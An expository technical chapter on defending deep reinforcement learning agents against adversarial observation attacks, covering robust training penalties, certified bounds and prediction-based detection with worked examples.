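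In the invented valley example, suppose first that the short bridge, worth 10 without an attack and 0 under full attack, is the only way across. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attacker must limit its attack so that a well-adapted agent could still earn 6, which leaves the agent able to learn. Now add the wide bridge, worth 7 without an attack and 6 under full attack. If the attacker attacks as strongly as the rule permits, the short bridge is worth 6 and the wide bridge 6.6, so the agent still learns to take the wide one. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the values are 7 and 6.7, and the agent goes back to the short bridge. In general, under the same assumption, the agent switches to the safer route when the gain under full attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss without an attack. Here the gain is 6 and the loss is 3, so it switches when $\alpha$ is below $2/3$.

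Schott and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a small grid world, where the attacker altered the agent's movements rather than its observations. The agent never reached the goal when it planned for the worst case, but it did when it planned with $\alpha = 0.3$.

In deep reinforcement learning the values in this rule are unknown, so the method estimates them. An additional network learns to predict the return for each state and attack size, using a slightly delayed copy of the agent in place of the well-adapted one. At every step the program compares 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the threshold. It then draws the actual size from a distribution that exceeds this limit only 1% of the time. Most attacks are much weaker than the limit, and the average size is less than a quarter of it. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction of the change.

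In the experiment, a SAC agent that had already mastered HalfCheetah trained for another 30 million steps under attack. Agents that trained against a constant attack size became robust at about that size but were noticeably weaker at others. Agents that trained against random sizes were robust over a wider range. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ scored higher than both kinds in the main comparison, with and without an attack, although in further tests with other attacks, an agent trained at a constant size sometimes beat it slightly at that size.

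This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the defence. Schott and colleagues used one robot and three training runs per setting, and they tested only with random changes and single gradient steps. They did not test with a learned attacker, which had already revealed weaknesses in the earlier defences. The method also brings back some of the machinery that VALT had removed, because it needs two extra value networks that must keep up as the agent changes. Schott and colleagues warn that if these networks fall behind, the attack either fades to nothing or jumps to full strength, and the agent can lose its robustness or even its ability to do the task.

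## Training the policy to tolerate any small change of input

An agent trained against one attacker may still lose to a stronger one. Robustness regularisation instead trains the agent without an attacker, in a clean environment, and adds a penalty to the training loss that covers every observation within the attack budget.

One reason to train the policy this way is to avoid the extra work of training a second learner to attack it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) add in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that the attacker's task can be harder to learn than the agent's.

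Early results of adversarial training were also poor. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a PPO agent's training steps on Hopper, and its return on clean inputs was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. A DQN agent trained on Pong with half of its frames attacked scored 10 on clean frames and −21, the lowest possible score, under ten-step PGD. Their alternating method did far better in 2021. But they already had a theoretical reason to work on the network itself in 2020, because their upper limit on the damage an attack can do is lower when the attack changes the action probabilities less.

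All the versions below share one form:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{robust}}$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss of PPO or DQN, and the weight $\kappa$ sets the importance of robustness. At $\kappa = 0$ training is ordinary. If $\kappa$ is very large, the policy can lower the loss most easily by ignoring the observations, as the coin-toss policy does in the three-state circle, so raising $\kappa$ may lower the clean return.

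The robustness term contains a maximum or minimum over the infinitely many observations within the budget. A gradient search such as PGD finds a bad observation but may miss the worst one. The alternative is to calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every observation within the budget.

### Interval bounds and the actions an attacker can induce

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of these calculations. It works out a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron, layer by layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at $l_i$ and every input with a negative weight is at $u_i$. Swapping the two ends gives the highest sum. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves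 other numbers unchanged, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval. The results are the input intervals for the next layer.

Take an invented network with two sensor readings, two hidden neurons and two actions:

$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$Q(\text{left}) = h_1 + h_2, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = h_1 + 0.2$$

If the true readings are 1 and 0.5, the neurons output 1.5 and 0.5. The action values are then 2.0 for left and 1.7 for right, so the agent goes left.

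If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. The second has a negative weight on $x_2$, so its lowest value is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and its highest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives 1.6 to 2.4 for left and 1.5 to 1.9 for right. The table repeats this for a smaller and a larger budget. With a budget of 0.3, the second neuron's sum can fall to −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

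| Budget | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $Q$(left) | $Q$(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.42 to 1.58 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 1.84 to 2.16 | 1.62 to 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 | 1.1 to 2.3 |

These intervals show which actions an attacker might induce. An action can't come out on top if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other action. With $\underline{Q}$ for the lower and $\overline{Q}$ for the upper bound, the remaining actions are

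$$\hat{A}(s) = \{\, a : \overline{Q}(s,a) \ge \max_{b}\, \underline{Q}(s,b) \,\}$$

At a budget of 0.04, right reaches at most 1.78 and left never falls below 1.84, so the set contains only left, which proves that no attack within that budget can change the action. At 0.1 and 0.3, the intervals overlap and the set contains both actions. For a robot with continuous actions, the network outputs a number for each joint, and the set contains every action between the lower and upper bounds on those numbers.

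At a budget of 0.1, the result is too pessimistic. The value of left exceeds that of right by $h_2 - 0.2$, and since $h_2$ is at least 0.3, left always has the higher value. The interval method doesn't establish this because it uses a low $h_1$ to calculate the value of left and a high $h_1$ for the value of right, although both are the same neuron. An attacker needs a budget above 0.15 to change this agent's action, but the interval method proves the agent safe only below 0.05. The calculated set therefore includes every action that an attacker can induce, but may also include some that no attacker can.

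Tighter methods, known as convex relaxations, express each neuron as a linear function of the original readings and substitute numbers only at the end. The two copies of $h_1$ then cancel, and the method proves the agent safe at 0.1. This takes more computation, though only by a constant factor. Including the bounds in the training loss also makes them much tighter than those of an ordinary network.

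### Penalties that treat each state separately

Zhang and colleagues derived the first of these penalties from their state-adversarial model, which is why it goes by the name SA regularisation. For every state in the training data, it penalises the largest divergence between the policy's output on the true observation and its output on an altered one:

$$L_{\text{SA}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

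For a PPO robot, the network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The usual measure of divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

The penalty is 0.5 if an attack can move one joint's mean action by one standard deviation of the noise, and 2 if it can move it by two. An ordinary gradient search for the worst $\hat{s}$ can't start from the true observation, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so has no gradient. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or replace the maximum with an upper bound from a convex relaxation.

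A DQN agent simply takes the action with the highest value, so all that matters is whether that action stays on top. With $a^*$ for the action that the agent chooses on the true observation, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{SA}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[ Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*) \big],\; -c \Big\}$$

The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads by a small margin $c$ on every allowed observation. In the worked example at a budget of 0.1, the inner maximum is −0.1, because left always leads by at least 0.1. Interval bounds estimate it at 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3. Training on the bound therefore keeps changing the network after the agent is already safe, until the network is also easy to prove safe.

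The largest gain on a robot came on Humanoid, whose observation has 376 numbers. The lowest return under five kinds of attack rose from 884 for ordinary PPO to 6,074 for PPO trained to tolerate input changes, and the clean return rose too. Zhang and colleagues also trained DQN agents with either a gradient search or convex relaxation. On Pong, both agents scored a perfect 21 under PGD. Using the relaxation, Zhang and colleagues could prove that every action of the relaxation-trained agent was stable, but they could not prove this for any action of the search-trained agent. On RoadRunner, a chase game, the score under attack was 20,402 with the search and 44,732 with the relaxation.

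SA regularisation penalises a switch between two equally good actions as much as a switch to a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid this with a method called RADIAL. Its main idea is to minimise an upper bound on the loss that the agent would have under attack. For PPO they build a worst-case policy from the output bounds:

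$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s) = \begin{cases} \underline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{if } A(s,a) \ge 0 \\ \overline{\pi}(a|s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives each action with a positive advantage (one better than the policy's average) the lowest probability an attack could cause, and gives each worse action the highest. Replacing the current policy with $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ in the PPO loss gives an upper bound on the loss under attack, so $L_{\text{PPO}}(\hat{s}) \le L_{\text{RADIAL}}(s)$ for every $\hat{s}$ within the budget. Training on this bound raises the minimum probability of good actions under attack and lowers the maximum probability of bad ones.

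For DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues got better results by penalising the overlap between intervals:

$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\, \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big) \Big]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, and $Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$ is how much worse action $y$ is than $a$ on the true observation, or zero if it is no worse. In the worked example, right is worse than left by 0.3, so at a budget of 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 × (1.9 − 1.6 + 0.15) = 0.135. If right were worse by only 0.01, the penalty for the same overlap would be about 0.003.

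In tests on four Atari games, RADIAL agents trained with a budget of 1/255 also withstood larger changes. Under PGD with 5/255, they scored 21 in Pong and 23,820 in RoadRunner, while agents with SA regularisation scored −20 and 3,350. RADIAL training took 17 hours instead of 35. But PGD is a rather weak test, because it only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, regardless of how good or bad the replacement is. In Freeway, both kinds of agent sometimes scored slightly higher under attack than without one.

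### Damage that builds up over many steps

SA regularisation and RADIAL both apply their penalty to each state separately, so a regularised agent, like the agent at the two bridges, may keep to a route that is dangerous under attack. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the route passes so close to a bomb that even a slight deviation is enough to hit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ditch runs alongside the agent's path, three cells away. Falling in gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. At each step, an attack within the budget can make the agent move one cell toward the ditch instead of forward. The ordinary value of that step is almost the same as that of a forward step, because it is calculated as if no further attack occurs and the agent walks back to the path. RADIAL's weight $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is therefore close to zero, and the penalty hardly discourages the step,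 even though three such steps put the agent in the ditch.

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, deals with this by learning a worst-case action value. A separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns from the agent's ordinary experience to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \hat{A}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where $\hat{A}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker might induce in the next state, and $\underline{Q}$ now stands for the critic's estimate. Ordinary Q-learning has a maximum over all actions in the same place. One cell from the ditch, the worst inducible action is worth −100. Two cells away, it leads to a state worth −100, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth −99. On the path it is worth −98. The critic thus rates the whole route as dangerous, and the agent learns to prefer one further from the ditch.

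WocaR-RL adds two terms to the loss. The first raises the probability of actions that the critic rates highly:

$$L_{\text{wst}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \sum_{a} \pi(a|s_t)\, \underline{Q}(s_t,a)$$

The other is the SA penalty with each state weighted by the difference between its best and worst action values, so that the network becomes most stable where a wrong action would lose the most reward. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

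WocaR-RL's advantage is mainly against an attacker that plans. In BankHeist with an attack budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 1,214 under PGD, while SA regularisation and RADIAL each scored 1,176. Under the director-and-actor attack of Sun and colleagues, WocaR-RL scored 754, SA regularisation 489 and RADIAL 508. WocaR-RL took 18 hours to train, one hour more than RADIAL. On Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent learned to walk with its body lowered, while an agent trained against a learned attacker jumped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that the jumping agent had overfitted to its attacker.

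In theory, the worst-attack critic converges to a lower bound on the agent's return under any attack within the budget, because $\hat{A}$ includes every action such an attack can induce. But the critic is a neural network and makes errors, and for robots the program only approximates the minimum, using 50 steps of gradient descent. The critic's estimates can therefore guide training, but they don't guarantee that the agent's return will stay above them under attack.

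Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, published in September 2026, dispense with the extra network as well. Their method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return from the runs that PPO has already collected. It uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate how one policy would perform from data gathered with another. Each run gets a weight that reflects how much more or less likely it would be under RADIAL's worst-case policy:

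$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)}, \qquad \hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\, R(\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that gathered the data, $\tau_i$ is one of the $N$ runs, $T$ is its length and $R(\tau_i)$ is its return.

Suppose an agent earns 10 if it chooses correctly twice in a row and nothing otherwise. It chooses correctly with probability 0.8 each time, so about 64 of 100 runs succeed and the average return is 6.4. If the bounds show that an attack could cut this probability to 0.4, each correct choice contributes a factor of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each successful run gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The estimated worst-case return is 64 × 0.25 × 10 / 100 = 1.6, which is what an agent that chose correctly with probability 0.4 each time would earn on average. Computing this estimate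 doesn't require running an attack. Because the factors multiply along the run, the estimate accounts for damage that accumulates over successive choices.

Training can then use one of three losses:

$$-\hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}), \qquad \big(J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}})\big)^2, \qquad \max\big(0,\; J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}})\big)$$

The first raises the worst-case return directly. The second narrows the gap between the clean and worst-case returns, and the third does so only when the worst-case return is lower. None of the three was best on every robot.

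The multiplication is also the method's weak point. In the example, a run with ten correct choices has a weight of 0.001 and one with ten wrong choices would have a weight of 59,049, so a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues start with a small attack budget and increase it gradually, use estimators that vary less, and calculate the weights over short windows instead of whole runs. The windows make training more stable but limit how far ahead the method can account for the damage.

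Two further weaknesses follow from the formulas. RADIAL sets the probability of each action separately in its worst-case policy and evaluates actions by their clean advantage, so the policy may not match any attack that could really happen. Reweighting can't add events that are missing from the data. If none of the collected runs ends in the ditch, the estimate leaves out the penalty for falling in.

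Even so, when Andam and colleagues compared six methods, Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. It also added the least training time. With similar batch sizes on HalfCheetah, it took 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with 1.9 times for SA regularisation, 2.0 for RADIAL, 2.1 for WocaR-RL and 3.9 for PA-ATLA. While rebuilding the earlier methods, Andam and colleagues found an error in the noisy gradient search of the published SA code, which later projects had copied. They also found that the published WocaR-RL code leaves out the state weights. Some earlier results may therefore come from code that doesn't match the published description of the method.

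### Certificates for a single decision

A certificate is a proved limit on what any attack within the budget can do. The simplest kind concerns one decision, and an agent can use it while acting. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take a DQN agent that has already finished ordinary training and change only how it picks its actions. The agent knows that the true state lies somewhere within the budget of what it observes. For each action, it calculates a lower bound on the network's value over all those possible states, and it takes the action with the highest bound:

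$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \in B(\hat{s})} \underline{Q}(s,a)$$

Loose bounds can make the agent choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent in the worked example observes the readings 1 and 0.5 and allows for a budget of 0.3. The interval bounds are 0.9 for left and 1.1 for right, so it goes right. But the true minimum for left is 1.4, and left is the better choice. Lütjens and colleagues use linear bounds instead. When a ReLU's input can range from $l$ below zero to $u$ above it, they bound its output from below by a line with slope $u/(u-l)$. In the example, this raises the bound for left to 1.36, so the agent correctly goes left.

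They also allow a separate budget for each input, because a robot's position and velocity have different scales. In a simulation, their agent steered past another pedestrian while an attacker or random noise altered its reading of that pedestrian's position. The ordinary agent collided more often as the errors grew, and allowing for a larger budget reduced the collisions.

The bound applies to the value the network calculates, which Lütjens and colleagues assume is correct. If the network overestimates an action's value, the certificate will too. The network also calculates this value as if nobody will attack later. As Liang and colleagues note, an action that appears safe now can lead to a state in which the agent is very vulnerable.

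A certificate that the action doesn't change avoids the first problem, because it doesn't depend on the values being right. If it holds at every step of an episode, the return can't change either. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in Pong and Freeway. In BankHeist they could certify only 98.4% of the actions, which leaves about 16 uncertified over 1,000 decisions. Even with only two possible actions at each of these, there are 65,536 sequences to check, and each may lead to states with more uncertified decisions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the return this way is infeasible for most tasks.

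Oikarinen and colleagues propose an estimate that takes less computation, the greedy worst-case reward. At every step, the program calculates the set $\hat{A}$ and makes the agent take the action in it with the lowest value. In a small test on Freeway, the estimate matched a full search at three budgets, and at two others it was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. It therefore isn't a strict bound, but it can show how little a stepwise certificate covers. In RoadRunner with a budget of 1/255, an SA agent with 60% of its actions certified scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 by this measure. Its true worst case could be almost anywhere between the two, since loose bounds may have added actions to $\hat{A}$ that no attack can induce. The RADIAL agent scored above 44,000 on both.

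### Certificates for a whole episode

Another approach bounds the return directly and lets individual actions change. A Pong agent can afford a wrong move while the ball is far away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before it acts. The noise partly hides the attacker's changes. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode and can spend it at any time:

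$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert_2^2} \;\le\; B$$

Randomised smoothing had already applied the same idea to image classifiers, where the attacker makes one fixed change. But in an episode, the attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the noise and adapt. Kumar and colleagues proved that this adaptation doesn't weaken the guarantee. For the bound, the worst attacker spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation.

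The bound then follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a given return without an attack. In the worst possible combination of agent and task, it succeeds exactly when the noise on that one number stays below some threshold. Without an attack the noisy change is centred on 0, so the threshold must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attack moves the centre to $B$, and the probability of success becomes

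$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the agent reaches the return in 95% of clean episodes and $B$ equals $\sigma$, it still does so in at least 74% of attacked ones. At $B = 2\sigma$ the guarantee drops to 36%. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee by lowering $B/\sigma$, but it also makes the task harder, which lowers $p$. In Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average return was higher than what undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

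Kumar and colleagues constructed a case that reaches the formula's bound exactly, so the formula can't be improved without using facts about the particular task. For an ordinary task it is pessimistic, and it is weak over long episodes because a single budget covers every frame. On an 84 by 84 image, a common size for Atari agents, an attack of 1/255 on every pixel has a Euclidean length of 84/255, or about 0.33. Over 1,000 frames, the total length is about 10.4. For $\sigma$ to equal this $B$, the agent would have to add noise about ten times as large as the range from black to white. The certificate is useful against brief or very faint attacks, but not against the steady attack used in most Atari experiments.

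A certified average can also hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that penalises variation:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

An agent that earns a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an average return of 9. At $\beta = -0.4$ the agent scores 5.4, so it ranks below one that always earns 6.

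To find the bound, Li and colleagues replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search: all distributions of episodes within a certain divergence of the clean one. This turns the search into a convex problem with two unknowns. They estimate the answer from sampled episodes and subtract a margin for sampling error, so the result holds with 99% confidence. To calculate the divergence, they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their own bound, but Li and colleagues do not prove it for theirs. The method also excludes the $L_\infty$ budget, which most defences use.

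Li and colleagues trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion and compared the bounds they could certify. In a simulated moon landing, the bound rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell again at −0.8. They explain this with the example of a machine that wears out, where a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change its decision. An overly cautious agent makes unnecessary repairs. Moderate caution therefore improved the bound even when the aim was a high average return.

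All of these certificates depend on a budget chosen in advance, and a change of another kind can fall outside it while looking harmless to a person. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary agents were more robust than SA and RADIAL agents to images with altered brightness or contrast, a slight rotation, or compression artefacts. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" for methods like their own, because training with bounds gives no certificate for observations the agent has not yet seen.

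## Predicting what the agent should be seeing

An observation attack can change what an agent currently sees but not its past actions. If the ball in Pong has been moving down the screen for several frames, it will almost certainly be slightly lower in the next one. Prediction-based defences use this regularity and leave the policy unchanged.

An agent that has learned its task well keeps its skill this way, because nobody retrains it. It also doesn't have to practise under attack. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* that a physical robot may damage itself during adversarial training. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't practise against an attacker at all, as Yang and Xu (2024) note in *DMBP*, because it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts in the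 environment during training.

Xiong and colleagues add a theoretical argument for restoring the true observation. A state-adversarial Markov decision process may have no policy that is best from every state, but restoring the true observation returns the agent to an ordinary Markov decision process, for which it already has a good policy. This argument depends on accurate reconstruction, and in the three-state circle an agent that doesn't know where it started can't always recover the true state from past observations and actions. Because the policy is unchanged, the agent at the two bridges also still takes the short, narrow one, where a poor estimate can make it fall.

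### Visual foresight

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, by Yen-Chen Lin and three colleagues, introduced the idea to deep reinforcement learning. An image classifier that detects a suspicious picture can refuse to label it. An agent in the middle of a game still has to do something, so Lin and colleagues wanted a defence that would also give it something to act on. At each step, the program does the following:

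1. A frame prediction model takes the last $m$ frames and the last $m$ actions and predicts the current frame, $\hat{x}_t$.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once from the frame it has received, $x_t$, and once from the predicted frame.
3. The program adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_a \big|\pi(a|\hat{x}_t) - \pi(a|x_t)\big|$$

4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $H$, the program reports an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise it acts on the frame it has received.

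This sum is the L1 distance. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and 2 if they have no action in common. (A DQN outputs action values, which the program must first turn into probabilities.)

Comparing actions has an advantage over comparing pixels. A predicted frame always contains errors, and these may well be larger than the attacker's changes, so a pixel comparison could easily miss the attack. But the attacker designs those changes to push the policy towards another action, which isn't true of prediction errors.

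In a hypothetical step of Pong, the ball is moving down and the threshold is 0.5. The table shows the policy's output for the predicted frame and for three frames the agent might receive.

| Frame | Up | Stay | Down | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |
| True | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Strongly attacked | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Mildly attacked | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

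The true frame sets off no alarm, and the agent moves down. The strong attack would have made it move up, but the distance of 1.40 sets off the alarm, so the agent uses the first row and most likely moves down. The mild attack sets off no alarm. It does no harm to an agent that always takes the most probable action, but an agent that samples its action from the probabilities now moves up 25% of the time instead of 5%. In general, an attacker can shift up to $H/2$ of the probability from one action to another without setting off the alarm. A lower threshold reduces this amount, but ordinary prediction errors then cause more false alarms.

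Lin and colleagues tested the defence on DQN agents for the Atari games Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, ChopperCommand and MsPacman. They trained three agents per game from different random starting points, then recorded a million frames of play per game to train the predictor. During recording, the agents chose 30% of their actions at random, which made the training data more varied. They trained the predictor to predict one step ahead, then three, then five. Its training data included no attacked frames, so the defence isn't tailored to a particular attack.

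The attacks were FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and a slower method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a harmful change by optimisation. All three had access to the policy network and a budget of 0.003, slightly less than one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. Lin and colleagues compared visual foresight with three detectors from image classification, which examine the current input without predicting it from the past:

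- Feature squeezing smooths the frame with a small median filter and compares the network's outputs before and after.
- An autoencoder compresses the frame and reconstructs it. Lin and colleagues gave it the same architecture and amount of data as their predictor, but no information about actions.
- The dropout method runs the policy 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of attack.

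In the detection test, the attacker attacked at each step with a probability of one half, and detectors had to find only the attacks that changed the agent's action. In all five games and against all three attacks, visual foresight compared favourably with the other detectors. It also worked when the attacker altered 200 frames in a row, about 13 seconds of play, which left the predictor with only attacked frames to work from. Its predictions remained usable, presumably because the attacker had designed the changes to mislead the policy and not the predictor.

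Lin and colleagues then varied the share of attacked steps from none to all and measured the agents' scores. Agents that acted on predicted frames kept performing well even when a large share of the steps was attacked, while agents that responded to a detected attack with a random action did not. Detecting the attack therefore helped little without a good replacement for the frame.

Detection depended heavily on the quality of the predictor. In Pong, Lin and colleagues saved six versions of it during training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and those with smaller prediction errors detected attacks better. The defence therefore suits games and controlled settings, such as indoor robotics. In an open street, where appearances vary widely and much of what comes next is uncertain, even a good predictor would often be wrong.

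### An attacker who knows about the predictor

All these attackers were static. Lin and colleagues called defence against an adaptive attacker an open problem, but gave two reasons to think that such an attacker would struggle to defeat visual foresight.

The attacker can't change frames that are already in the agent's memory. To mislead the predictor, the attacker must therefore start altering frames $m$ steps before the moment it wants to exploit. Altering these extra frames should make the attack easier to spot.

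The other is that an attacker who misleads the predictor must also get it to output a frame that makes the policy choose a wrong action. Lin and colleagues knew of no frame prediction model that could output adversarial examples for another network.

Neither argument is conclusive. An extra attacked frame makes detection more likely only if it can set off the alarm, which responds to differences between actions. The alarm would miss changes that mislead the predictor about a later frame but leave the current action unchanged. The other argument is inconclusive because an attack can succeed even if the predictor has no tendency to produce adversarial examples. An attacker with access to both networks can compute a gradient through the predictor and the policy together, just as PGD can run through a filter and the network behind it. Whether a small budget is enough is an empirical question.

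Attacks on world models provide some evidence. A world model is a learned model of how the environment changes, and Dreamer agents use one to learn from imagined experience. At every step, such an agent makes two estimates of its situation. The prior uses only its previous estimate and last action, and the posterior also uses the new image. These correspond roughly to the predicted and received frames in visual foresight, except that a Dreamer agent always acts on the posterior.

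*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four Dreamer-type agents across 20 simulated tasks. Half were robot-arm manipulation tasks, and half came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. The attacker had full access to each agent and altered its camera images with one of five aims: to change its action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower its estimate of future reward, push its internal state away from the correct one, or widen the gap between its state estimates before and after seeing the image (the prior and posterior).

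The last of these attacks targets the agreement between prediction and observation. On the Control Suite tasks, it roughly halved all four agents' scores compared with random noise. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, dropped from 0.819 to 0.421, where 1 means full marks at every attack budget tested. A learned model of the environment is therefore not naturally immune to small changes in its input. But this attack was the most harmful of the five in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task. The attack that lowers the agent's estimate of its prospects was the most harmful in 32, and the one that makes its actions more random was the most harmful in 28.

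This weakens the case for trusting a predictor, but it doesn't show that visual foresight would fail. An attack that widens the gap between prediction and observation would tend to trigger detection. To avoid that, an attacker must keep the two in agreement while making both lead to the wrong action, which is harder. Visual foresight also uses a separate network to predict an image, while a Dreamer agent's predictions and actions depend on the same internal state.

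The benchmark also includes results relevant to the timing of attacks. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores on four Control Suite tasks when the attacker altered only some of the frames.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Attack on estimated prospects | Attack on agreement with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.442 | 0.607 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.678 | 0.763 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
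| Every second | 0.922 | 0.678 | 0.804 |
| Every fourth | 0.954 | 0.890 | 0.959 |
| Every sixth | 0.962 | 0.940 | 0.964 |

Attacks on every fourth or sixth frame did little more harm than random noise, and the attack on agreement did no more harm than noise. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that clean frames help the agent correct its internal state. This fits Lin and colleagues' view that an attacker has to alter many frames to mislead a model with memory.

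Attacks in the first half of an episode did more harm than the same number in the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that early errors stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a robot that falls over early has more time left to lose reward, whether or not it has a memory. But if early errors do persist, an attacker could mislead a predictor early and benefit later.

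The scores under full attack also show that having a predictor doesn't protect an agent by itself. Dreamer agents predict constantly, but they update their estimate with every attacked image. Visual foresight instead discards the suspicious frame, at least for the current action.

### Detecting and denoising a robot's readings

Xiong and colleagues apply the same general plan to robots whose observations are lists of joint angles and speeds. They train two recurrent autoencoders, networks that read a sequence of observations one at a time, compress it and reconstruct it. One, the detector, learns to reconstruct normal sequences. It reports an attack if any number in its reconstruction of the current observation differs from the received value by more than a set threshold. The other, the denoiser, then replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one.

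Unlike visual foresight, this method doesn't use the agent's actions, and it uses the current observation along with the earlier ones. It can therefore correct a reading that it could not have predicted from earlier observations alone, but the attacker's latest change also enters the model that is supposed to remove it.

The denoiser trains on pairs of attacked and true observations. Xiong and colleagues first record the finished policy running normally, then compute attacks on the recorded observations, so the robot never has to act on a false reading, which could be dangerous. They use two gradient attacks, one that pushes the agent away from its preferred action and one that lowers its estimated action value. The method still requires a lot of data. The HalfCheetah recordings contain 10 million observations, and Nakanishi and colleagues needed the same number of environment steps to train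 an ATLA agent there.

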